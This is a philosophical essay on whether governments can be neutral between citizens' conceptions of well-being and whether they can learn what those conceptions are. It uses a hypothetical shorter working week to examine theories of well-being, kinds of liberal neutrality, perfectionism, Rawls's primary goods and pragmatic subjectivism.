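# Can a government be neutral between its citizens' views of well-being, and can it learn what those views are?

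## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A person's well-being, or welfare, is how well that person's life goes for that person. Policy-makers are increasingly interested in promoting it directly, which Hersch, in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, tentatively links to disillusion with purely economic measures after the 2008 downturn. A government that aims to improve lives needs a public standard, the measure of well-being it actually uses to make decisions. Its citizens have their own conceptions of well-being, which are views, often unspoken, of what makes their lives go well, and these conflict. Many liberals hold that the state should be neutral between them, favouring no permissible conception of the good life over another. It is unclear whether a public standard could meet that demand, or whether officials could even find out what their citizens'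 conceptions are.

Suppose a government can shorten the working week from 40 hours to 36, cutting each worker's pay by about 5 per cent. Rosa, Tom and Miriam build furniture in the same workshop, for the same hours and the same wage, and under the new law each would have Friday afternoon off. Rosa thinks a life goes well when it has a lot of pleasure and little pain. She would enjoy the free afternoon more than anything the lost pay could have bought, so by her standard the law makes her better off. Tom cares about achievement. He is trying to master a difficult craft and he learns it at the bench, so spending four fewer hours there each week is a loss to him, even though he expects to enjoy his Fridays. Miriam wants a life of religious observance. She prepares for the Sabbath on Friday afternoons, so the law is a large gain for her, though it would be worth little if the free afternoon fell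 on a Tuesday.

Even if officials could forecast all of this perfectly, they still could not say whether the law makes people better off. Tom gains by Rosa's standard, since his weeks will be more pleasant, but loses by his own. The two standards disagree about a single life, so the problem is not just that the law suits some people and not others, as a new bus route might. More data about Tom will not settle which standard the government should use, so someone has to choose one.

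In *The Quest for the Good Society*, a paper for a New Zealand Treasury seminar, Boston (2013) argues that an official cannot avoid the choice by asking something that sounds more technical, such as whether the law is efficient. Efficiency means making better use of resources, and "better" is a value judgement even when everybody shares it. Boston concludes that the state must endorse a particular conception of the good, but the point about efficiency does not support that conclusion. It shows only that every evaluation needs some standard, and a standard might still be fair between Rosa, Tom and Miriam.

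Two distinctions narrow the question. The first is between what is good for a person and what is morally good. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, imagines Korva, a student who becomes convinced that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. If she gives it up, she enjoys her meals less, drifts from her friends and loses some of her health. Assuming that the moral case is sound, she leads a morally better life that is worse for her. Similarly, Tom could think the shorter week is just and still think it makes him worse off. The second distinction is between what is good in itself for someone and what is good only because of what it brings. Visits to the dentist are good only in the second way, so they do nothing for someone with no teeth. The same is true of pay. Almost nobody thinks that money is an ultimate good, so the 5 per cent matters because of what it would have bought, and one again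 needs a view of what is ultimately good for people to know how much it matters.

### Theories of well-being

Philosophers have developed several theories of what that ultimate good is. Unlike a citizen's conception of well-being, a philosopher's theory is meant to be true of everyone, or nearly everyone. But citizens' conceptions often resemble these theories, and so do the measures that governments use.

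Hedonism, the general form of Rosa's view, holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. The standard test case comes from Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give you, for the rest of your life, whatever experiences you thought most valuable, such as writing a great novel, without your ever knowing that you were on it. If only experience counts, the machine gives you everything that matters for your well-being. But most people who want to write a novel want to actually write it, and on the machine they never do. A desire theory, on which well-being consists in getting what you want, therefore ranks the machine well below a real writing life. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure when they care about activities for their own sake,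 so the intuition that reality matters could be a useful habit of mind rather than a guide to what is ultimately good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry warns against dismissing hedonism because of this objection alone.

Desire theories owe much of their present standing to welfare economics. Pleasure can't be observed directly and is hard to compare between people, but choices can be observed, and economists came to treat them as revealing what people prefer. An example from Derek Parfit raises a problem for the simplest desire theory, on which every fulfilled desire makes a life better. Someone injects you with a drag that makes you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The doses are free and plentiful, and taking them is neither pleasant nor painful. On the simple theory, your life now goes better because you fulfil a powerful desire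 every day. A hedonist would say you have gained nothing, and here the hedonist seems right.

The usual revision is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, since few people want a life of addiction. But a young monk, raised in a monastery from early childhood, might choose to stay there only because he has no idea what life would be like as a cook or a gardener, the other jobs open to him. To allow that he might have been better off outside, some theorists turn to the desires a person would have if fully informed. Both revisions make the theory more plausible, but they also make it harder for an official to apply by observing people's behaviour, which was what attracted economists to it.

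On life satisfaction theories, well-being consists in a person's own judgement of how their life is going overall. Surveys commonly measure that judgement on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant contrasts this view with hedonism using the case of a struggling painter, who is poor, often rejected and miserable. The painter would be happier as an accountant but firmly judges that the painting life is better. A hedonist has to say that accountancy would be better for the painter, while a life satisfaction theorist says that painting is. Plant also argues that life satisfaction theories give the same verdicts as the version of the desire theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole, so the two may be the same theory.

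All these theories allow that a person might gain nothing from friendship or knowledge. Objective list theories rule this out, because they hold that certain goods benefit people whether or not they want them. The philosopher William Frankena's long list of candidates includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Heathwood tests such lists by asking whether a supposed good still benefits someone who neither enjoys nor wants it. In his example, Ira, a happy autistic man, keeps up friendships through his twenties because people have told him he should. He takes no pleasure in them, they get him nothing else he wants, and when he lets them lapse he wonders why he didn't do so sooner. If friendship is on the list, those friendships benefited him. Hedonists and desire theorists deny that they did, and Heathwood agrees with them.

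One might answer that a relationship with so little warmth was never friendship. A similar reply is harder to make about Heathwood's other case, in which a student called Doualy dutifully learns a lot of medieval Japanese history but never cares about it or has any use for it, because she plainly has the knowledge. Defenders of lists can say that goods benefit people only when they also bring some enjoyment or satisfy some desire, which is a large concession, or they can insist that Doualy is a little better off without noticing.

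Perfection theories explain what belongs on the list. On the version that descends from Aristotle, things are good for people because they develop human nature, for instance the capacity to reason. John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who, knowing all her options, develops an overriding wish to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If the best life is the one a fully informed person would want, then counting grass is best for her. On a perfection theory it is a poor life, because it wastes her talents. The theory need not prescribe one way of living for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) points out that people differ in temperament and talent, so one person may develop best through art and another through athletics. But the theory does imply that some ways of living lack value even for people who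 fully embrace them.

In politics, "perfectionism" also means the view that the state may promote better ways of living over worse ones. A person can hold either kind of perfectionism without the other. For example, someone can believe that a life spent counting grass is wasted and also that the government should not discourage it.

### Two uses of "subjective"

Arguments about well-being policy constantly depend on the word "subjective", which people use in two senses. Sometimes it means that what is good for a person depends on that person's attitudes. Heathwood defines subjectivism as the view that something is ultimately good for you if and only if you have a positive attitude towards it, such as wanting or liking it, or it involves your having such an attitude towards something. For an attitude like wanting, the thing you want must also be the case, or you must at least believe that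 it is. At other times "subjective" means that well-being consists entirely in states of mind.

Whether a person's good depends on their attitudes is a different question from whether it is a state of mind. On a desire theory, if you want to write a novel, your good depends on your attitude but also on whether the novel exists, which is a fact about the outside world. Hedonism makes your good a state of mind, but if pleasure is a kind of sensation, it benefits you whether or not you think it important. Plant therefore classes hedonism as an objective theory. Heathwood holds that being pleased about something is itself a positive attitude, and so classes a closely related theory as subjective. Hawkins (2010) defines subjective theories as those that make welfare depend on a person's actual or hypothetical mental states, which covers both desire theories and hedonism. In what follows, a subjective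 theory is one on which a person's good depends wholly on that person's attitudes. "Subjective well-being" refers to survey data about how satisfied or happy people are, or how they feel, and a government can collect such data without accepting any subjective theory.

The difference matters for Tom because a minister might promise to judge the shorter week by people's own standards, but then measure its effect on their mood. Tom's mood improves on Fridays, but his life has got worse by his own standards, so the minister has broken the promise without noticing.

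### How much a state must care about well-being

A government could try to avoid the problem by not making well-being a goal of policy. How far it can do so depends on how large a role well-being would otherwise have. Strong welfarism is the view that promoting well-being is the sole goal of public policy. Weak welfarism makes it one goal among others, so that a government may also care about liberty, equality or the natural world for their own sake. Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, finds the weak view plausible and notes that various policy-makers have held it. Kwarciński (2019), in *On the Importance of the Philosophy of Well-being*, describes a weak approach on which governments should choose policies that make people better off over policies that make them worse off, other things being equal. This approach is hard to reject, but it still raises the problem, because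 a government needs a standard of well-being to judge whether a policy makes people better off.

Rights and fair shares often don't settle which law a state should choose. This is a problem for the most serious proposal for keeping the state neutral, which is that it should guarantee everyone's rights and a fair share of resources and leave people to decide what to make of their lives. Neither a 40-hour week nor a 36-hour week violates anyone's rights. In the workshop, everyone would lose the same pay and gain the same free time under the shorter week, so the shares are equal under both laws. The state has to choose between them on some other basis, and keeping the present law is also a choice. Letting each worker choose their own hours is a good answer where it is practical, but it works less well for goods that people can enjoy only together. A free afternoon is worth more to Miriam if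 her congregation has it too, and more to Rosa if her friends do.

Budgets raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A health minister can perhaps work with only a notion of health. But if a prime minister cares at all about how the budget affects people, she has to compare health, education, defence and infrastructure when dividing money between them. Hersch argues that this comparison requires an account of overall well-being.

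Hersch also points out that much of the philosophers' disagreement about well-being doesn't affect government policy. Buying a birthday present for your spouse may satisfy a real preference of yours while the search for the perfect gift makes you anxious, so a desire theorist and a hedonist can disagree about whether it is good for you, but no liberal government has a policy on birthday presents. The disagreement does matter for national parks, which liberal governments have policies on. If most people have no wish to spend time outdoors, parks are a waste of money according to a preference theory but may still be a sound investment according to an objective list theory. The disagreement also matters for working hours. Most states already regulate them, and few citizens think this is beyond the state's proper role.

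### Neutrality and knowledge

A public standard can fail Tom by being biased against his view of a good life, or by depending on facts about his view that no official can learn. Kwarciński separates these problems when assessing pragmatic subjectivism, the proposal that policy should promote well-being as its beneficiaries see it, whatever well-being really is. Two independent objections are that the proposal is less neutral than it looks and that officials may have no way of learning people's personal standards.

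Suppose officials had a complete and accurate record of every citizen's standard. They could then work out how Rosa, Tom and Miriam would each fare under the new law, each by his or her own standard. They would still have to set one length for the working week, and the record would not give them a rule for weighing Tom's loss against the gains of the other two. If they simply counted how many people gained and how many lost, Tom could object that people with lives like his would lose whenever they were in the minority. If they asked how much pay each person would give up for the free afternoon, he could ask why money should be the measure. There may or may not be a rule to which he could not reasonably object.

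Suppose all three accept such a rule as fair between their views. To apply it, officials need to know what those views are, and their only evidence is how people behave and how they answer questions. They can see that Tom works overtime, but he may do so because he loves his craft or because he is behind with the rent. They can ask him, but he may never have ranked his priorities, and he may answer differently next month. Even Haybron and Tiberius, who make the case for pragmatic subjectivism in *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy* (2012), accept, in a line Kwarciński quotes, that there is often "no canonical representation of what a person truly values or wants". If so, the government could have a perfectly neutral rule and be unable to apply it.

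In practice the two problems affect each other. A survey that asks only how happy people felt yesterday gives officials a fair picture of Rosa's life by her own standard but a poor one of Miriam's by hers, so a government that relies on it favours Rosa's view.

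## What neutrality could require of a state

Liberalism grew out of arguments for religious toleration after Europe's wars of religion in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. *Liberal neutrality on the good* (Arneson, 2003) describes state neutrality as an attempt to extend that toleration to every controversy about what makes a life worth living. On this view, a government that takes no side between Catholics and Protestants should also take no side between Tom's devotion to his craft and Rosa's pursuit of pleasure.

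A state can take sides through the consequences of its policies, its purposes, its reasons or the way it hands out help. *Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) defines a kind of neutrality for each of these, and the same law can be neutral by one definition but not by another. The definitions concern "conceptions of the good", which cover more than well-being. Miriam's conception of the good includes duties to God and the flourishing of her congregation, as well as what benefits her.

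### Neutral effects

A state breaks neutrality of effects if it adopts a policy that makes some conception of the good more or less successful without offsetting the difference for its rivals. Success can mean having many adherents or being easy to live by. The 36-hour week breaks this kind of neutrality because it makes Rosa's and Miriam's lives easier to lead and Tom's harder. The 40-hour week does the reverse. If officials treat it as the baseline, keeping it doesn't count as a breach, but then Tom has an advantage only because the law that suits him came first. If the government adopted the 36-hour week, it might compensate Tom by keeping the workshop open on Friday afternoons for anyone who wants to practise. But to know whether this made up for his loss, it would have to measure success at a craft and success at worship in the same units.

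The policies that liberals care about most also fail to be neutral in their effects. Patten points out that legal protection of basic liberties makes it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to flourish than it would be if the law locked people into them. A monastery will probably be smaller if its monks may leave. A fair distribution of wealth also makes life harder for people with expensive tastes, such as a love of vintage champagne. Liberals don't think they owe compensation to the monastery or the champagne lover, so they evidently don't believe in a general duty to be neutral in effects. This is why most neutralists have given up the idea.

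Neutrality could instead concern opportunities. Joseph Raz, a leading critic of neutrality, took it to require that everyone have an equal prospect of realising whatever conception of the good they choose, which is nearly as demanding as equal success. *Liberalism and Capabilities* (Lehning, 1990) defends neutrality but requires only that people have a reasonable opportunity to realise their conception. A state can meet that requirement, but probably with either length of working week, so the requirement doesn't help it choose between the two.

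### Neutral aims and justifications

Perhaps neutrality depends on what the government is trying to do. A state breaks neutrality of aim if it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It breaks neutrality of justification if its fundamental reason for the policy involves a judgement about how valuable some conception is. A state can break the first without breaking the second. For example, ministers who believe that religious people commit fewer crimes might promote religious observance solely to reduce crime. Their aim would be to favour religion, but their justification would be neutral.

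By these tests, whether the shorter week is neutral depends on why the government adopts it. Ministers pass both tests if they want to spread scarce work among more people, but fail both if they think people should spend less of their lives working because leisure is a better way to live. Tom loses the same four hours a week in either case. He might resent the government more in the second case, since it has judged his way of life inferior, but in the first he could still complain that it gave his interests too little weight.

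Patten's main objection to both tests is that they count too many policies as neutral. Suppose legislators make the majority's religion the official one. They have no view about whether it is true or valuable, but they expect that citizens will more readily accept the state's authority if the state associates itself with the majority's faith, and that this will help the state achieve its other goals. Their justification is neutral because it doesn't appeal to the merits of the religion, yet establishing a church is a very clear case of taking sides.

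Steven Wall's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism describes a possible fix. Besides giving neutral justifications, the state must not set out to favour one permissible way of life over another, even as a means to a neutral goal. This rules out the ministers' plan to reduce crime by making people religious. It less clearly rules out the plan of Patten's legislators, which could work even if the official church gained no members.

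### Neutral treatment

Patten therefore asks whether the policy itself is equally accommodating to rival conceptions of the good. He gives the example of a philanthropist with two worthy projects to fund. She could divide her money so that the projects come as close as possible to equal success, or she could give each the same amount. Neutrality of treatment resembles the second option, because it equalises the help the state gives each conception rather than how well each one fares.

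Suppose a local authority opens a field to any team sport. If many residents want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, the cricketers may never find enough players for a game. Patten thinks the authority has still treated them neutrally, because they have the same right to the field as everyone else. By contrast, a state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15 per cent and those used in its rival at 25 per cent treats the two unequally, even if the tax changes nobody's habits and legislators have no opinion about either way of life. A state with an established church also treats religions unequally, since it gives one a status that it withholds from the others.

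Equal treatment is harder to define for working hours. Patten describes three strategies. The state can set general rules and otherwise stay out, as it does when it separates church and state or leaves the allocation of goods to the market. It can provide things that are useful under nearly every conception of the good, such as a fire service that protects both synagogues and sports clubs. Or it can support rival pursuits one by one, as a council does when it builds a skateboard park and then adds squash courts and a swimming pool for people who don't skate.

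Staying out would do little for Miriam, whose congregation needs the same afternoon free. Providing all-purpose goods looks more promising, since free time and money are both useful in almost any life. But the new law trades some of one for more of the other, and Tom and Rosa disagree about whether the trade is worthwhile. Supporting each pursuit separately may work best. The government could make Friday afternoon free by default, let someone whose holy day falls in midweek take the four hours then, and let Tom spend them at the bench for his usual pay. Equal hours are a rough measure, but officials can use it without knowing how much anyone gains.

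Patten's reason for wanting equal treatment is fairness. If a town spends general tax revenue on an expensive lacrosse facility and builds nothing comparable for anyone else, residents who don't care about lacrosse pay for other people's sport. Being free to take up the game doesn't make this fair to them, because they have an interest in pursuing the aims they actually hold. Patten calls this interest self-determination and thinks the state should give everyone a fair opportunity for it. He treats this as a reason for the state to weigh against others, not as an absolute prohibition. The reason is weightier where religion, sexuality or family is at stake, so the state would need a stronger justification for obstructing Miriam's Sabbath than for taxing lacrosse.

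As Patten acknowledges, this argument depends on a wider view of justice, in which the state owes people fair shares of resources, not equal success. Someone who thinks justice requires Tom's life to go as well by his standard as Rosa's goes by hers will not think it enough that the cricketers have an equal right to the field.

Self-determination isn't a neutral value either, though Patten doesn't claim that it is. Older liberal arguments have the same structure. Gaus's *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* discusses the philosopher Charles Larmore's view that John Stuart Mill defended neutral political principles by appealing to an ideal of individuality that is far from neutral. Miriam might reject that ideal because she thinks that what matters is obeying God, whether or not she worked out her beliefs for herself.

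### Respect for persons

Larmore's own argument appeals to respect for persons. Persons are distinctive because they can think and act on the basis of reasons, so to respect them we must engage that capacity. The political principles we force on people should therefore be as justifiable to them as they are to us. But people who reason well still disagree about the good life. To justify our principles to all of them, we have to set aside our contested views and argue from common ground. On this argument, a state may promote a good that everyone accepts but not a disputed one.

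Tom's case shows why this is attractive. If a minister tells him to leave his bench because leisure is the better part of life, she gives him a reason he has considered and rejected. But he can see the force of the argument that the law will create jobs for people who have none, even though the law leaves him worse off.

Perfectionists reply that we owe respect to people's capacity to reason, not to every view they hold. Raz pointed out that people can revise their views in response to argument. Suppose the minister is right about leisure, since a perfectionist wouldn't defend promoting a mistaken ideal. If she publishes her evidence and invites Tom to respond, she seems to treat him as a rational person. She may even show him more respect than a colleague who avoids the subject does.

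Martha Nussbaum answers that people's doctrines are deeply bound up with their search for the meaning of life. When a government publicly denigrates a doctrine, it suggests that the people who hold it are worth less than other citizens. This is convincing for Miriam's religion, and perhaps for Tom's craft if he would hardly know who he was without it, but less so for a preference for working late on Fridays. Wall points out in his entry that an argument from identity does not protect commitments that are not central to a person's life, and many policies affect only those.

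Wall distinguishes three standards for how well people must have reasoned for their views to deserve this respect. Under a demanding standard, they must be disposed to keep the view as they learn more and reflect on it critically, and many common views would fail. Under a moderate one, the view must be minimally consistent and fit the evidence they already have, which still excludes ways of life built around astrology. Nussbaum's standard requires only that the view come from an effort to find meaning or value in life. It protects almost everyone, including people whose views owe very little to reasoning, even though the argument began from people's capacity to respond to reasons. Nussbaum could say instead that people deserve respect as seekers of meaning, however badly they reason, which may be right but is a different argument from Larmore's.

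Gerald Gaus defends a stricter principle: a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it. He argues that anti-smoking policies fail this test because, although we may all value health, we disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the harm. The 36-hour week would fail too, since Tom values free time but ranks it below practice. The principle would tend to leave the state with no law on hours, which suits Tom much better than Miriam.

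Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, responds that a state can rely on modest judgements about the good that nobody could reasonably doubt, such as that human relationships contribute to the good life of "most, if not all, people". The perfectionist Simon Caney had suggested another, that long days of monotonous, ceaselessly repeated tasks make for an impoverished life. This seems a fair reason to improve the lives of assembly-line workers, but it doesn't apply to Tom, who is learning something difficult and loves it. Mang accepts that there will be exceptions, and favours subsidies and other measures that don't directly force anyone to live differently. A compulsory limit on working hours would directly force some people to do so.

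### The case for promoting better lives

Raz thought that strict neutrality would endanger much of what people cherish in their culture. Opera is the usual example, since it is expensive to stage and might disappear without public money. Raz also argued that people are autonomous only if they have an adequate range of valuable options, so a state that wants to promote autonomy may have to preserve some of those options. Patten replies that complex liberal societies already offer thousands of options. In a later essay, Raz himself surmised that almost all societies have an adequate range, but that many deny it to poor people, foreigners and other groups. Redistribution and laws against discrimination would help with that problem, and neither requires the state to decide which ways of life are best.

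Arneson imagines that a state receives a windfall and can subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. Refusing to do so seems perverse. Patten replies that even this subsidy could hurt somebody, because if cheap opera tickets draw audiences away from musicals, the remaining fans of musicals may face higher prices and worse shows. But he accepts that this unfairness is slight, and that a modest subsidy would be defensible, even at taxpayers' expense, if it saved opera from vanishing. I think this is a considerable concession, but a consistent one, since he never treated neutrality as an absolute bar.

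Patten's more general worry is about people who don't respond to such policies. Suppose a government shortens the working week to discourage overwork, and most people in Tom's workshop come to love having Fridays off. Tom doesn't. He has lost hours at the bench, and fewer of his colleagues now care about the craft and could teach him. Even if the government was right about what makes a good life, the policy has made Tom's life worse.

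George Sher argues that governments can't avoid influencing how people live. Every law changes incentives and shapes preferences, whether or not anyone intends it to, so a government that does this deliberately doesn't reduce people's autonomy any further. Neutralists tend to answer that the intention makes the influence insulting. Ronald Dworkin accepted that other people's examples and ideals influence all of us, but wanted that influence to come from millions of free individual choices, not from a majority using the law. Perfectionists have a good reply to the charge of insult, which is that a state enforcing a disputed view of justice also presumes that some citizens are mistaken, and few people think this denies their equal status.

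Sher also questions whether reasons that weigh heavily in our own lives should count for nothing in public policy. Schefczyk (2012), in *Neutralism, Perfectionism and Respect for Persons*, thinks that neutralists can agree with him. One official may support compulsory schooling because knowledge is good in itself, and another because it gives access to higher pleasures. Neither does anything wrong, as long as they have reason to believe that citizens generally accept the policy as reasonable, whatever the citizens' own reasons are. On this account, it matters a great deal whether Tom, who is worse off with the shorter week, could still regard the law as reasonable.

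### The danger of oppression

Some neutralists appeal to the dangers of state power. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) argued that a free society could unite around a single religious or moral doctrine only through "the oppressive use of state power". He thought this was as true of a liberal moral doctrine as of the Christianity of Aquinas or Luther. This is a good argument against trying to make everyone share one doctrine, but it doesn't rule out funding an opera house, which a state can do without requiring anyone to believe that opera is valuable.

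A broader argument for neutrality is that officials who are barred from promoting their own ideals have one less motive to oppress people. Sher calls this "prophylactic neutrality" and replies that legal rights provide enough protection. The United States funds the arts and regulates public obscenity in the name of ideals of the good, and its citizens still have rights against the government. Clarke, writing in the same journal issue as Schefczyk, answers that those rights may be a form of neutrality. A state could be neutral in its core arrangements and still adopt perfectionist policies elsewhere.

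Rawls held a view of this kind. He required neutrality on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, but not on many of the economic and social questions that legislatures regularly consider. The length of the working week looks like one of those questions. If so, Rawls's principle would not stop a legislature from choosing 36 hours because it thinks leisure makes lives better. Clarke mentions a different rule, which requires neutrality wherever the state uses coercion and so would apply to a legal limit on working hours.

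Clarke then offers a reversed version of Pascal's wager. We don't know whether the truth about the good life would justify forcing people to live by it. Perhaps God exists and requires a certain form of worship, and a life without it is badly impaired. A perfectionist government that knew this might feel bound to make people attend. Clarke's point is that this danger arises even if the government is right. If the truth would justify such force, neutrality protects us from something terrible. If it wouldn't, we lose only the benefits of perfectionist policies, and Clarke thinks the protection is worth that loss.

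A neutral state may give up more than Clarke allows. Promoting the good could justify force only if living well mattered so much that it outweighed people's own choices, and in that case a neutral state would give up something enormously important. Clarke says that it would be bold to defend oppression on such grounds. Most people would agree, but they would be relying on their conviction that oppression is wrong, so the wager adds little. Clarke also argues that a perfectionist state is more likely to oppress people because it has more reasons to act, but some of those extra reasons favour restraint. A government that thinks autonomy is central to a good life has a further reason to leave Miriam alone. Clarke replies that we can't be sure restraint would win. That is fair, but it makes the advantage of neutrality depend on a guess about how governments behave.

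### Primary goods as a neutral measure

Even a state that accepts neutrality needs a way to compare how its citizens are doing. Rawls proposes using primary goods, which are things people need whatever else they want. They include basic rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. His proposal comes from a thought experiment, the original position, in which people's representatives choose principles of justice without knowing anyone's class, talents or conception of the good. The representatives can't ask for what would help with religious worship or carpentry, because they don't know whether the people they represent want either, so they seek primary goods.

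Rawls based this list on what people need as free and equal citizens, who can act justly and can form, revise and pursue a view of the good. He did not want to derive it by surveying the doctrines people actually hold and taking a kind of average. A government that used the list would compare what people have to build their lives with, not how well those lives go. Comparing primary goods is therefore a substitute for measuring well-being, not a neutral way of measuring it.

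Two early critics, whose objections Piper summarises in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, still doubted that the list was neutral. Adina Schwartz argued in 1973 that if the parties prefer more primary goods to fewer, they will help to create a society that prefers more wealth to less, which someone who turned out to be a socialist would find unacceptable. In the same year, Thomas Nagel argued that primary goods favour individualistic plans of life over those that depend on particular relations between people. For example, money and personal liberty are more useful to someone who wants to live independently than to someone who wants to keep a communal Sabbath.

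Piper notes that these objections assume the parties are real people who will later live in the society they have chosen and remember choosing it. If the original position is only a device for working out what is fair, nobody leaves it and learns that she is a socialist. This answers the charge that Rawls tricks the parties into betraying their convictions, but it doesn't help the actual socialists and Sabbath-keepers who would have to live with the measure. Rawls accepted that his principles would not be neutral in effect and claimed only neutrality of aim, so he could admit that his list suits some lives better than others but deny that this is unfair.

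If the list contains income but not leisure, the shorter working week counts as a 5 per cent loss for everybody, which is absurd in Rosa's case. Rawls considered adding leisure, but officials would then have to decide how much pay four free hours are worth, and any figure would be closer to some workers' valuations than to others'. Amartya Sen raised a different problem, that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Lehning prefers Sen's solution, which is to measure people's capabilities.

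### Neutrality among ideals that reason cannot rank

Wall, a perfectionist, has proposed a principle that combines perfectionism with neutrality. Suppose that several ideals of the good are open to the members of a society, that each has adherents there, and that there is no rational basis for ranking one above another. Then, to the extent that the state promotes the good, it should support those ideals neutrally.

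This view gives neutralists more than one might expect from a perfectionist. On this view, fully reasonable people can live by different ideals, and the state may not favour one of those ideals merely because most voters or officials prefer it. If reason can't rank a life of craft against a life of religious observance, a government may not arrange the working week to promote Miriam's life at the expense of Tom's. Perfectionists keep their central claim that the state may favour better ideals over worse ones. It could support Tom's apprenticeship and offer nothing to the man who counts blades of grass. It could even act against worthless or demeaning ways of life, as Raz wanted.

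To apply the principle, officials must decide which ideals reason can rank, and citizens disagree about that too. Miriam probably thinks that serving God is better than making chairs. If the state treats the two as equally good options, it contradicts part of what she believes, even though it gives her the same support as Tom. A neutralist like Larmore would avoid this by having the state express no view on the merits of either life. Wall accepts such contradictions. In *Political perfectionism and spheres of state neutrality*, he argues for neutrality in particular areas, including religion, language and speech, and acknowledges that what neutrality requires in each area depends on controversial judgements about the goods of human life.

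## Promoting well-being as each citizen sees it

A government that wants to make lives better without ranking them could judge each citizen's well-being by that citizen's own standard. For Rosa, it would judge the shorter week by pleasure; for Tom, by progress in the craft; and for Miriam, by religious observance. This is the idea behind pragmatic subjectivism, which Haybron and Tiberius proposed in 2012 and developed in a 2015 article. The view is subjectivist only about how governments should decide, so an official can follow it whatever she thinks well-being really is, even if she has no opinion about it.

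### From respect to personal welfare values

Haybron and Tiberius assume weak welfarism. Their argument about which standard to use starts from respect. People are autonomous agents with "sovereign authority over their personal affairs", and few affairs are more personal to Tom than how well his life goes for him. A government that adopts a policy for Tom's benefit should therefore be able to justify it to him. The policy is justified to Tom if he would consent to it when moderately well-informed and reflective.

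A minister fails this test if she tells Tom that the shorter week is good for him because it will be more pleasant. More information about his Fridays won't change his mind about pleasure. To justify the policy to him as a benefit, she has to show that it makes his life better by his own standard.

The test is what Tom would accept after moderate reflection, which keeps the imagined Tom fairly close to the real one. If perfect reflection were required, a minister convinced of hedonism could say that Tom would eventually accept hedonism too. But as Kwarciński points out, the test leaves unclear whether hypothetical consent is enough or whether the real Tom must also agree.

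Officials also need to know which of Tom's attitudes make up his standard. Economists would usually look at the preferences his choices reveal. Haybron and Tiberius think preferences are too unstable to serve as his standard, and that people adapt them too easily to bad circumstances. Someone who has been poor for years may stop wanting what she can't have, and a government that satisfied only her remaining wants would do little for her. People also act against what they care about. Suppose Rosa accepts overtime whenever her manager offers it, and regrets it every time. In Haybron and Tiberius's terms, she has good values but bad priorities. Her choices suggest she wants the money more than the free time, but if you asked her what makes her life good, she would talk about her free time.

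They therefore want policy to promote people's values. Tiberius has argued elsewhere that valuing something means both judging it good and having certain emotional dispositions towards it. Rosa values her free time if she thinks it is worth having and tends to look forward to it and resent losing it. Such an attitude is likely to last longer than a passing want.

Values can adapt too. The monk raised in a monastery prefers to stay because he has never known anything else, and he may value obedience and simplicity for the same reason. Learning a few facts about how gardeners live might change his preference but probably wouldn't change values he has held for twenty years. Moving from preferences to values therefore helps more with Rosa's overtime than with the monk.

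The last step is to leave out values that have nothing to do with a person's own well-being. Tom might vote for higher taxes to relieve a famine abroad, knowing that he will be worse off. If officials counted his concern for the famine's victims as part of his well-being, they could claim that taxing him makes him better off. Haybron and Tiberius avoid this by restricting the standard to personal welfare values, the values that people see as bearing on their own well-being. Health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering are typical examples.

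People have many such values and rank them differently, which is a reason not to have any single comprehensive measure of well-being. Combining health, friendship and enjoyment into one number would require giving each a weight, and Rosa and Tom would choose different weights. Haybron and Tiberius think that a government's headline figures should include subjective well-being, because so many people value it deeply, and perhaps should also include measures of other values. They expect officials to use such evidence to find benefits they would otherwise overlook. For instance, city planners might learn that low-traffic zones help neighbours make friends, and count this as a reason to create one.

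### Why a preference standard takes sides

Haybron and Tiberius argue that a government which adopts any subjective theory of well-being has to say that some of its citizens are wrong. This includes the preference satisfaction theory, which many economists consider the modest option because it seems to let people decide for themselves what is good for them. Aristotelians and Thomist Catholics, for example, believe that certain things are good for people because of what human beings are, whether or not anyone wants them. An essay from the Happier Lives Institute points out that most desire theories also leave no room for your own judgement of what is good for you. If you think that satisfying your strongest desires does you no good, a simple desire theorist will say that you are mistaken.

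Miriam's case shows that the difference can matter in practice. She and a preference theorist agree that the free afternoon is good for her. But suppose the government could either help observant people keep the Sabbath or, more cheaply, run a campaign that makes them stop caring about it and want something easier to provide. If well-being is just the satisfaction of whatever preferences people end up with, the campaign could be as good for Miriam as the free afternoon. By her own standard it would be a disaster, even if she no longer thought so afterwards. A preference theorist could avoid this conclusion by counting only her current preferences, but would still say that observance is good for her because she wants it, while Miriam thinks she wants it because it is good for her.

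Being told this by her government harms Miriam in a way Nussbaum calls expressive subordination, in which the state publicly ranks some citizens below others even though it may leave everyone free to live as they like. A state that adopts an official theory of well-being could be telling Miriam that it considers her understanding of her own life mistaken, even if every policy based on the theory suited her.

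Wall (2014), in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, replies to Nussbaum that respect has to depend partly on how well people reason. But Aristotelians and Thomists have thought about well-being at least as carefully as preference theorists have, so a state can't easily justify overruling them by claiming that they reason poorly.

Pragmatic subjectivism seems to avoid expressive subordination because officials use Miriam's standard without saying whether it is correct. Kwarciński objects that this is not neutral either. He argues that saying the state should not promote any one conception of the good is itself a claim about what is good for people, and that it encourages a liberal way of life over a communitarian one. He also argues that pragmatic subjectivism is a theory of well-being, since policy-makers who follow it focus on people's values, and some philosophers hold that well-being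 consists in fulfilling one's values.

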